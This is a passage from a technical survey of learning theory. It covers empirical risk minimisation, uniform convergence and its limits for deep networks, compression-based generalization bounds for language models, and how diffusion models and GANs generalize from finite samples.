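Suppose the true label is always a star. One ERM outputs a star on the sample inputs and, on every other input, the name of the set of inputs outside the sample. If the inputs are uniform on a million points, this classifier is wrong on at least 99.97% of them after 300 examples. A second ERM outputs only stars unless the name of a set appears in the sample, in which case that label identifies the correct classifier. Its error can exceed ε only if the true set has probability above ε and the sample misses it, so (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples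 suffice for confidence 1 − δ. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is 300 examples, however many inputs there are. With infinitely many inputs, the second ERM still PAC-learns the class, but the first does not.

Two dimensions describe the gap, and both equal the VC dimension when there are two labels. The graph dimension is the largest number of inputs on which models can be right or wrong in every pattern, relative to some reference labelling. The number of examples the worst ERM needs is roughly proportional to it. The Natarajan dimension can be smaller because it also requires the wrong models to agree on a wrong label for each input, and it gives a lower bound on the number of examples any algorithm needs. In the example, the Natarajan dimension is 1 and the graph dimension is the number of inputs. For k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂k times the Natarajan dimension,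 or about 47 times for 1,000 labels, so a finite label set limits the gap. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) shows that some ERMs for linear multiclass models also need more examples than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of labels.

Daniely and colleagues suggest, as a rough principle, that a good ERM can return only a few different models for each possible truth. The better ERM above can return at most two.

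### Estimating all risks without the sample average

In all these failures, the sample average gives a poor estimate of some model's risk, but another estimator might be accurate for every model. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, study infinitely many yes/no quantities and ask when some estimator can estimate all their means accurately at once. One example uses the same fair bits as the convex problem. In every sample, some coordinate has an average of 0, but someone who knows the bits are fair can answer 1/2 for every coordinate without looking at the data.

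An estimator exists if, for every radius, countably many balls of that radius cover the set of possible lists of means, where the distance between two lists is the largest difference between corresponding means. The basic procedure goes through the centres of the balls in order and returns the first one that agrees, within a margin, with the sample averages on the first n coordinates. Compactness would give a finite cover, but a countable one is enough here because the required sample size may depend on the distribution. The condition is not necessary, because if the means can be any list of 0s and 1s, a single example reveals them all even though no countable cover exists.

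Devale and colleagues propose minimising such estimates as an alternative to ERM. But if the bits are independent and each mean can be either 1/3 or 2/3, no estimator finds all the means. Regularised ERM still learns the convex problem with these bits, because the proof that it does so holds for every distribution. A problem can therefore be learnable even when no method can estimate the risks of all models.

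In *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*, Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026) note that without restrictions on the distribution P, no estimator can handle a class of infinite VC dimension with a single sample size. They restrict P to distributions whose coordinates are not too strongly dependent. Any event with probability at least α under P must have probability at least some β(α) > 0 under the product of P's marginals. Bivariate normal distributions qualify if their correlations are bounded away from 1 and −1.

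Under this restriction, a single sample size suffices for estimation exactly when the class has finite linear VC dimension, which counts only points that differ in a single coordinate. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because they can pick out any subset of points on a circle, but their linear VC dimension is 2, because a convex set meets a line in an interval.

The sample average may still fail in such cases. One example is the class of all sets that contain exactly one cell from each row and column of a million-by-million grid. If we draw 100 cells uniformly, with probability about 99% no two share a row or column, so some set in the class contains all of them. That set has sample frequency 1 but probability one in a million. Holzman and colleagues avoid this error with a more complicated estimator that divides the space into a grid and uses the weak dependence between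 coordinates. For real-valued functions, *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) also calls the sample average a poor choice and constructs an optimal replacement under minimal assumptions.

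## Uniform convergence and deep networks, 2016 to 2026

The classical theorems cover a neural network of fixed size. If its activations are continuous and its weights, inputs and labels range over compact sets, Jennrich's law applies to every continuous loss, and the ERM is consistent. But developers who get more data usually train larger networks, so the sample may never become large relative to the hypothesis class.

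An image classifier with 1,649,402 32-bit weights belongs to a class of at most 2 to the power 52.8 million members. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the finite-class bound from the first section limits the largest gap Δ between empirical and population error to about 19. Learning theorists call this bound vacuous because it holds for every model anyway, since two error rates can never differ by more than 1. With this network, the bound stops being vacuous at about 18 million images. But if the network grows in proportion to the sample, at 33 weights per image, the bound is about 19 at every sample size.

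Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*) adapt the definition to this situation. They consider a sequence of learning problems, each with its own distribution, class and sample size, and ask whether the expected value of Δ tends to zero along the sequence. If the problem stays the same and only the sample grows, this is the ordinary Glivenko–Cantelli property.

### Fitting random labels

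The classifier in the example is a small version of the Inception network, and its images come from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained it twice, once on the true labels and once on random ones. They did the same with a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Without any explicit regularisation, the accuracies were:

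| Images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With the same training settings, fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true labels. On CIFAR10, the networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

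A bound that holds for every distribution must also hold when the labels are random. With random labels, the gap between training and test error on CIFAR10 is about 0.9, so no distribution-free bound for this class can be much below 0.9 at 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum of 1 for such a class.

Limits on the weights do not explain the difference either. Data augmentation and weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised test accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels on ImageNet.

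Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates. They project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and number them from left to right. The network has n hidden units, and unit j outputs zero up to a point just left of input j and then rises. They set the first unit's output weight to fit the first label. The second unit outputs zero on the first input, so its weight can be set to fit the second label without changing the fit to the first, and so on. For 50,000 images with 2,352 pixel values each, 102,352 weights are enough. Quite small continuous models can thus memorise a training set, as the classifier in the first section does.

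### Bounds that grow with the sample

Later bounds therefore covered only networks that training is likely to reach. Most replace the number of weights with norms, such as the distance of the weights from their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these norms change with the sample size. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once 99% of the sample had a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.

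The distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input) grew roughly in proportion to n. Two leading bounds have this product in the numerator and only √n in the denominator. Both grew at least as fast as n^0.68, while the test error fell as n^(−0.43). At these rates, sixteen times as much data would reduce the test error by 70% and multiply the bounds by at least 6.6.

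How the bounds change with the sample size n depends on the training settings. When Nagarajan and Kolter updated the weights on 32 examples at a time, the bounds fell as n grew, but at a rate of n^(−0.23), slower than the test error's n^(−0.44).

### A bound over the algorithm's own outputs

A better choice of class might give a tighter bound, so Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest class that a proof by uniform convergence could use. They set aside samples with total probability at most δ and keep only the models that the algorithm returns on the other samples. The tightest bound is the largest gap |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| over all these models and all the remaining samples, when the samples set aside are chosen to make that largest gap as small as possible.

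Their example is a linear classifier for two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part made up of D independent normal coordinates with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The squared length of the noise part is close to 32.

The weights start at zero, and one gradient step per example adds y times the input to them. After n examples, the signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of all the noise parts, each multiplied by its label. Multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, so that a positive score means a correct answer. The scores are then:

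- on a training example, 4 from the signal, about 32 from the example's own noise part, and a random term from the other examples;
- on a fresh example, 4 from the signal and a similar random term;
- on a training example with the sign of its noise part reversed, 4 − 32 = −28 and a random term.

The random term has a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D), which is about 1 with 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. The classifier then fits the whole sample and gets about 0.004% of fresh examples wrong, but it misclassifies every reversed training example.

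Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample has the same distribution as the original. If we set aside samples with total probability at most 1/4, a random sample and its reversal both remain with probability at least 1/2. The class therefore contains a model that has almost no population risk but is wrong on every example of some remaining sample. If we proved a bound for each model separately, we could set aside that model's bad sample, but uniform convergence requires setting aside the same samples for all models.

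By the theorem, for every ε > 0 and δ ≤ 1/4, if D is large enough relative to n, the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. This holds even if every model in the class has population risk below ε.

The second example has a compact input domain. The two classes are uniformly distributed on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n examples, with n ranging from 4,096 to 65,536, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then projected every training point onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it, even when trained on about 60,000 points.

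Plots show that the decision boundary bends around each training point so that the nearest point on the other sphere falls on the same side. A random test point is very unlikely to fall in one of these bends. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general have a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with many tiny fluctuations that depend on the sample. The evidence that the network misclassifies the moved points in the spheres example is experimental, while the corresponding result for the linear classifier is proved.

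### Gaps in the harmless direction

In both examples, the offending model's empirical risk on some sample is much higher than its population risk, which does not weaken the bound given by the basic inequality. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but reply that existing proof techniques control both directions. They show that this includes PAC-Bayesian bounds, which concern random choices of model and are usually stated in one-sided form.

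Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that if an algorithm is consistent, a one-sided bound over its outputs always exists, because one can exclude the samples on which it does badly. The existence of such a bound therefore does not explain why the algorithm works. A useful proof needs a class that one can describe without already knowing that the algorithm succeeds.

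### Surrogate models

Negrea and colleagues apply uniform convergence to a different model g, a surrogate that behaves much like the trained model f̂:

R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − Rₙ(g)] + [Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(f̂)].

Only the middle bracket requires uniform convergence. A surrogate that fits the sample less well than f̂ makes the last bracket larger, but this is acceptable if the surrogate comes from a class with a smaller gap.

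One of their examples fails in a similar way. The inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the label indicates whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learned classifier errs only on inputs outside the training sample that match a training input with every bit reversed. If we reverse every bit and every label in the training sample, the classifier gets nearly all of the resulting sample wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

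The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input and averages the classifier's predictions over all the values those bits could have had. Its population risk equals the original classifier's on average, so the first bracket averages to zero. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, the original classifier's expected gap is at most 0.014 when the surrogate discards 20 bits, and at most about 0.00001 when it discards 30.

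Their other example is linear regression with more weights than examples, where many models, called interpolators, fit the sample exactly. A common choice is the interpolator with the shortest weight vector, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. Peter Bartlett and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the risk of this model can tend to the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value, even though the model fits all the noise in the labels. They called this "benign overfitting".

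Here the surrogate is the shortest interpolator of the same inputs with noise-free labels. Negrea and colleagues prove uniform convergence for these surrogates and recover a version of Bartlett's result for the expected risk when the inputs and noise are normally distributed. They first claimed slightly weaker conditions than Bartlett's, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses Bartlett's conditions. Nobody can compute this surrogate from real data, because the noise-free labels are unknown, but the proof requires only that it exists.

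### Only the models that fit exactly

Zhou and colleagues keep the original model and compare it only with other interpolators. In their setting, each input has a few signal coordinates with variance 1 and very many junk coordinates with total variance λ. The label is a linear function of the signal plus noise with variance σ².

The junk parts of different examples are almost orthogonal, so the minimum-norm interpolator fits the noise in each label by adding a small multiple of that example's junk part to the weights. The junk part of a fresh input is almost orthogonal to all of these, so the memorised noise hardly affects the prediction. If the number of junk coordinates tends to infinity with n fixed, and n then tends to infinity with λ/n tending to zero, the risk tends to σ².

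The squared length of this weight vector is about σ²n/λ. A ball large enough to contain it also contains models whose gap grows without limit, roughly as √(n/λ). Even if the class is restricted to the algorithm's own outputs, the tightest two-sided bound for a wide range of interpolating algorithms is at least 3σ² in the limit, while proving consistency would require a bound of σ².

The result changes if the class contains only interpolators. Among interpolators whose norm is at most α times the minimum, the largest population risk tends to α²σ². An interpolator with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

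To see where the factor α² comes from, suppose an interpolator has an error of v in one signal weight. Its junk weights must then fit both the noise and this error on every training example, so the squared length rises from about σ²n/λ to (σ² + v²)n/λ. The population risk rises by the same proportion, from σ² to σ² + v².

This class depends on the sample, but the restriction is old. The argument for classes with a perfect classifier, in the section on VC theory, also considers only models with no errors on the sample. Here, however, the labels contain noise, so a bound has to be exact to prove consistency. An earlier bound of the right form, which Zhou and colleagues cite, is not exact because it includes a factor of 200,000(ln n)³.

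Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove a bound with the right constant for linear regression with any normal input distribution. With high probability, every interpolator whose weight vector has length at most B has population risk at most

(1 + γ)·B²·E(‖x‖²)/n,

provided that B is at least the length of the true weight vector. Here ‖x‖ is the length of an input, and γ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). With s signal coordinates and B² = σ²n/λ, the bound is close to σ²(1 + s/λ), which approaches σ² if λ grows.

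Koehler and colleagues' main theorem covers interpolators in any compact set of weight vectors. It replaces B²·E(‖x‖²) mainly with the square of the set's Gaussian width. This width is the expected size of the largest inner product between a random normal vector and a member of the set, after scaling for the input variances. From this theorem, they recover Bartlett's conditions for benign overfitting in a slightly more general form. They also obtain new consistency results for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

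The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear true function, so it does not apply to deep networks. Its bound depends on the size of the inputs as well as the norm of the weight vector, which shows why the norm alone can mislead. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm model and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images with wavelets lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm to 390. Preprocessing also changes the size of the inputs.

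### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

The bound at the start of this section treats all networks of the same size alike. A bound can instead favour some of them. Before seeing the data, give each model h a share P(h) of the allowed failure probability, with shares that add up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + B·√([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)),

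where B is the range of the loss. If a code describes each model as a string of bits, a model with a description of k bits can have a share of about 2^(−k), and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69k. A network with a billion weights can therefore have a useful bound if it compresses to a small enough file.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this method to obtain the first such bounds for language models. They counted each document as one example and smoothed the predictions to limit the log loss. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any bound at or above that is vacuous. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, ordinary training gives a validation loss of 4.35 bits but a bound of 70.76.

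To shorten the description, Lotfi and colleagues kept the initial random weights fixed and trained only a small number of parameters, which determine low-rank changes to some of the weight matrices. They then rounded each trained parameter to one of a few values. The bound fell to 12.12 bits per token. They also bounded how often the correct token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses, at 58.34% of the time, compared with 99.80% for random guessing.

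Compression raises the validation loss from 4.35 to 10.53 bits, and the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The guarantee provides little information about the ordinary GPT-2. The bounds for four larger models, with 354 to 849 million weights, are between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. More weights therefore did not make the bound worse, contrary to what one would expect from counting them.

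Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models much closer to those people would use. They take ordinary Pythia networks, at the point in training where each has seen about 20 tokens per weight, and round each weight to a few bits. They count tokens instead of documents as samples, which gives them a far larger sample. Successive tokens are not independent, so they use an inequality for dependent sequences that accounts for how much the loss varies.

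Let C be the length of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. With 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is about 0.1. For a vocabulary of size V, the risk of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original by at most

C·ln V + S·√C + √(2C) + (the increase in training loss from rounding),

where S measures the variation of the loss. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case in which the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats per token in all. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the risk is about 3.8, and a uniform guess costs about 11. An earlier token-level bound by Lotfi and others had a leading term proportional to √C, which would be at least 2.6 nats in this case.

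If the network and the data grow in proportion, C stays the same for a fixed number of bits per weight. The two largest terms then do not shrink, and the bound improves only because larger models' losses vary less and increase less when the weights are rounded. Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimate how much information from the data is stored in the weights, using the difference between the losses during training and the final loss. This amount grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so C falls with scale. The estimate gives worse bounds than the count of rounded weights for the models they tested, but it should give better ones above around 20 to 30 billion weights.

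Their guarantee is also limited to contexts that occurred in the training text. It bounds the model's loss when the next token in those contexts is freshly drawn, but not its loss on new documents.

Testing on held-out data is enough to estimate a finished model's risk, but the compression bounds help explain it by connecting low risk on new data to a measurable property of the trained network. As Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, no one has yet explained why large networks are so compressible.

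### The case for universal induction

Even a tight bound on the gap does not explain why the training loss is low. This is the main objection to classical theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026), and it concerns what the first section calls the approximation error. Danica Sutherland, one of the paper's three authors, also co-wrote both papers on interpolators.

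The paper illustrates it with functions whose inputs and outputs are integers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose we observe that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits these data and predicts 0 at 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, but predicts 9 at 0. The first belongs to the class of linear functions a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the finite-class bound is the same for both and gives no reason to prefer either.

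There are 19¹⁶ functions that agree with the three observations, and exactly one in 19 of them takes any given value at 0. Without some prior preference among these functions, the data therefore provide no information about the next value. Past experience cannot supply the preference by itself, because predicting which functions will come up next is another learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

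The paper's answer is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Lotfi and colleagues use a prior of the same kind, with the size of a compressed file as an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. However, a program's length depends on the programming language, and any function can be given a short program by choosing a suitable language. The paper therefore measures length relative to all the information the learner already has, including its own code and any data it can look up. It proves that a rival method can predict better than this version only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

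This guarantee is relative to other predictors, so the population risk can still be large when every available predictor is poor. Philosophers including Sterkenburg also dispute that Solomonoff induction is the right standard. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it can explain the success of deep networks only if they approximate it. The paper describes its evidence that they do as preliminary.

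## Training a generative model on a finite sample, 2017 to 2026

A generative model has to produce new examples that resemble its sample, so its target is the data distribution P. As with maximum likelihood, if the hypothesis class contains P, P is the only population risk minimiser under the log loss.

Minimising the empirical risk over an unrestricted class leads to copying the training data. With finitely many outcomes, such as the tokens in an earlier example, the ERM gives each outcome a probability equal to its frequency in the sample, so it can generate only outcomes that appear there. With continuous data such as images, no ERM exists because, as with normal mixtures, ever narrower peaks at the training examples raise the likelihood without limit. A model with such peaks generates near-copies of those examples.

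### The empirically optimal denoiser

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn a distribution indirectly by denoising. In training, a program adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a training image x. A network f estimates x from the noisy image y, with squared error ‖x − f(y)‖² as the loss. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little towards the network's output while lowering the noise level.

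For a given y, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the mean of x given y, written f\*(y). The function f\* is therefore the population risk minimiser over all functions, and the excess risk of any other denoiser f is the mean of ‖f(y) − f\*(y)‖². *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and the generator's distribution by the integral, over all noise levels σ, of the excess risk divided by σ³. A denoiser that is accurate enough at every noise level therefore generates a distribution close to P.

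The empirical risk replaces P with the n training images, each with probability 1/n, and averages over all possible noise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y came from training image xᵢ is then

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)).

The ERM over all functions is the corresponding conditional mean, f̂(y) = Σ wᵢ(y)·xᵢ, a weighted average of the training images.

Suppose the training points are −1 and +1, the noise level is 0.5 and the noisy input is 0.2. The two exponentials are exp(−1.44/0.5) = 0.056 and exp(−0.64/0.5) = 0.278, so the weights are 0.17 and 0.83 and the output is about 0.66. At noise level 0.1, the weight on +1 and the output are both almost exactly 1. If the data distribution is uniform on [−1,1], the correct outputs are about 0.15 at noise level 0.5 and 0.20 at noise level 0.1. As the noise level falls, the output of the empirically optimal denoiser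 approaches the nearest training point, so generation ends at a training point.

At a fixed noise level, however, this denoiser converges. Its numerator and denominator are sample averages, so by the law of large numbers f̂(y) tends to f\*(y) for every y. If the data lie in a compact set, both functions are bounded, and the excess risk also tends to zero. ERM over all functions is consistent here, unlike in the case of the memorising classifier, because the added noise makes each training example affect the estimate at neighbouring inputs. The copying comes from letting the noise level tend to zero with the sample size fixed.

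In high dimensions this consistency has little practical use. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), the empirically optimal score needs a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension to avoid memorising. Real diffusion models produce new images with far less data, so their networks or training must keep them away from the ERM over all functions. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with benign overfitting, because a diffusion model that reaches the global minimum of its training loss only copies its training data.

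The classical theory applies again when the class of functions is restricted. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) covers a bounded set of network weights with finitely many balls and uses Dudley's method to bound the gap between empirical and population denoising loss. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to training examples. The main network of Kadkhodaie and colleagues has 7.6 million weights and at most 100,000 training images, so a bound of this kind cannot explain its success.

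### Convergence of the sample on a compact domain

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. It also equals the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's means under the two distributions. The distance between P and the sample is therefore the gap Δ with 1-Lipschitz functions in place of losses. Subtracting a constant from a function doesn't change the difference between its means. On a compact domain, the 1-Lipschitz functions have finite covers once a suitable constant is subtracted from each, so the distance tends to zero as the sample grows.

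A generator that copies its training examples is thus consistent in Wasserstein distance, although it never produces anything new. If P has a density, however, the generator does not improve with n under other measures, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The set of training examples has probability one under the generator and zero under P, so the two distributions are mutually singular and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2, the maximum, for every n.

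Even the Wasserstein distance between the empirical measure and P falls slowly as the sample size n grows. For data of dimension d above two, *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) gives the rate n^(−1/d) on compact spaces, which agrees with Dudley's bound for Lipschitz functions. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (2021) derives the same rate for densities bounded above and below on a torus. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, replace compactness with conditions on the moments of P and prove bounds on all of Euclidean space.

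The rate is so poor because even a large sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space far from any example. If a million examples are drawn uniformly from the 100-dimensional unit cube, the smaller cubes extending 0.43 in each coordinate direction from the examples have a total volume of at most 0.28. Most new points therefore differ from every example by more than 0.43 in some coordinate. With a billion examples, most new points still differ from every example by more than 0.40 in some coordinate.

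The Wasserstein rate depends on the dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of pixels. Under the "manifold hypothesis", images lie on or near a curved surface inside the space of all pixel values. A lower dimension improves the rate but creates another difficulty for diffusion models.

### Scores without a bound

The score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. It equals (f\*(y) − y)/σ², where f\* is the optimal denoiser, y is a noisy image and σ is the noise level, so we can compute it from a denoiser. When the data lie on a thin surface and the noise is small, f\* moves y approximately to the nearest point on the surface, so the score at distance r from the surface has size about r/σ². For r = 0.1, this is 10 when σ = 0.1 and 1,000 when σ = 0.01.

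*Mathematical analysis of singularities in the diffusion model under the submanifold assumption* (2023) proves that the score grows without bound in this way, and notes that a loss with the score as its target becomes unbounded too. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for a compact smooth surface with a smooth density bounded away from zero, only the part of the score perpendicular to the surface grows. The terms that depend on the density along the surface stay bounded.

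Compact data therefore keep the optimal denoiser bounded, since its output is an average of data points, but they do not bound the score. An error of 0.001 in the denoiser at noise level 0.01 becomes an error of 10 in the score. With no noise, the score is undefined off the surface. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) points out that the original score-matching method is then inconsistent, because it requires the data's support to be the whole space. In an experiment on CIFAR10 images, adding normal noise with variance 0.0001 was enough to make the training loss converge. Generation also usually stops at a positive noise level. Kadkhodaie and colleagues, for example, stop at 0.05 of the full range of pixel intensity.

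The same geometry makes realistic output easy to obtain. At noise level σ, an error of δ in the score shifts the estimated nearest point on the surface by at most about σ²δ, plus a term of order σ². When σ is 0.01, a score error of 10 contributes only 0.001 to the shift. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) proves that generated samples rapidly approach the surface even when the score errors are not small. Realistic images are therefore weak evidence that the score has converged, and they do not show whether the generator visits each part of the surface with the right probability.

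### Generators that pass their own test

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use two competing networks instead of scores. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator gives each image a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to give high numbers to real images and low numbers to generated ones, and adjusts the generator to remove the difference between these numbers. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what successful training implies.

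In one version, the objective is the largest difference, over all discriminators with a given architecture, between the discriminator's average output on real images and on generated ones. Arora and colleagues call this the neural net distance. If every 1-Lipschitz function were allowed as a discriminator, it would be the Wasserstein distance, which cannot be estimated from samples of realistic size. They show that, for a normal distribution whose draws have length close to 1, a sample of any size polynomial in the dimension is at Wasserstein distance at least 1.1 from the distribution. Measured against such a sample, a generator that matched the distribution perfectly would therefore score much worse than one that memorised the sample.

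A finite cover gives uniform convergence over discriminators with p bounded weights, so about p/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the measured neural net distance within ε of the true one. The same theorem implies that no such discriminator can distinguish the true distribution P by more than ε from a generator that outputs only those p/ε² images. Training the discriminator on more images would not help, because the limit depends on its number of weights. With a million weights and ε = 0.1, a generator would need only about 100 million distinct images to pass, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem does not show that real generators have such low diversity.

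Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this by counting duplicates. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. In general, duplicates become likely when the sample size is around the square root of the number of equally likely outcomes. Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked these by eye.

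Arora and Zhang found that, for two GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the generators produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. A third method needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. A GAN trained on CIFAR10 produced duplicates within batches of 50 automobiles or 50 frogs, though the data set has 6,000 images of each. The duplicates they checked looked quite different from the closest training images, so the generators had not simply memorised the sample. In a rough further test, diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off.

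The test cannot distinguish a generator with a small set of possible images from one with a large set in which a few are very common. If one image has probability 10%, a batch of 20 will probably contain it at least twice. In either case, the generator has not converged to P, even though these GANs produced good samples and met their training objective.

### Denoisers trained on separate images

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested convergence more directly. They trained two denoisers on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 CelebA images, each 80 × 80 pixels, and generated images from both with the same initial noise. With up to 100 training images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training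 set, and the errors on training and test images matched at every noise level. Two networks each trained on 20,000 smaller photographs of bedrooms also produced very similar images.

Because both runs start from the same noise, such agreement is evidence about the functions as well as the quality of the images. The denoisers must give similar outputs all along the path to each image. However, from some starting noise the two paths separated about halfway and led to different faces.

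Agreement also does not show that the common function is f\*. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on 100,000 images of discs that varied in only five ways, such as position and size. At low noise, an optimal denoiser keeps only the five directions in which the discs can vary. The network kept others, and the fraction of the noise it left in grew as the noise level fell. They also rearranged the pixels of every face by the same permutation. This does not change the best possible error, because a denoiser could undo the permutation, but the network's error became much larger. For synthetic images made of smooth regions and contours, however, the network's error decreased with the noise at nearly the best possible rate.

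Simple statistics shared by the training sets can explain part of the agreement. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment with two sets of 30,000 faces and compared the results with the best linear denoiser, which depends on the data only through their mean and covariance. The two sets have almost the same mean and covariance, and the linear denoiser already predicts much of what the networks generate. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less. Finer features of the outputs still depend on the sample.

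Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that the outputs of models trained on small samples depended on which sample was used. They trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces and compared the networks' outputs throughout training. The outputs were most alike early on, then grew apart while the test loss continued to fall for a long time. At the lowest test loss, some generated faces had features close to those of particular training images, but almost none counted as copies by a standard criterion.

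Two denoisers can agree less with each other even as the population risk of each falls. Suppose they start with the same error, of size 1, so that they agree completely. If training reduces each error to size 0.5 and the remaining errors are perpendicular, both denoisers are closer to f\* but now differ by about 0.7. Garnier-Brun and colleagues saw this pattern in artificial data for which they could calculate the exact score. The networks learned the same coarse structure whichever sample they were trained on, and began to diverge when they learned finer structure. Stopping at the lowest test loss therefore gives the best denoiser on average, but that denoiser still depends on individual training images, which can matter for privacy.

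Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured how this dependence changes with the sample size n. They trained networks of four sizes on independent sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images and estimated how much information a generated image carries about which model produced it. Beyond a critical sample size, which is larger for larger networks, a fitted curve for this information falls in proportion to 1/n towards a floor that reflects random variation in training and bias in the estimate. Copying also stops near this critical size. The curve and related fits, made on the three smaller networks, predicted the information to within 7% and the image quality score to within 15% for the largest network trained on 250,000 images.

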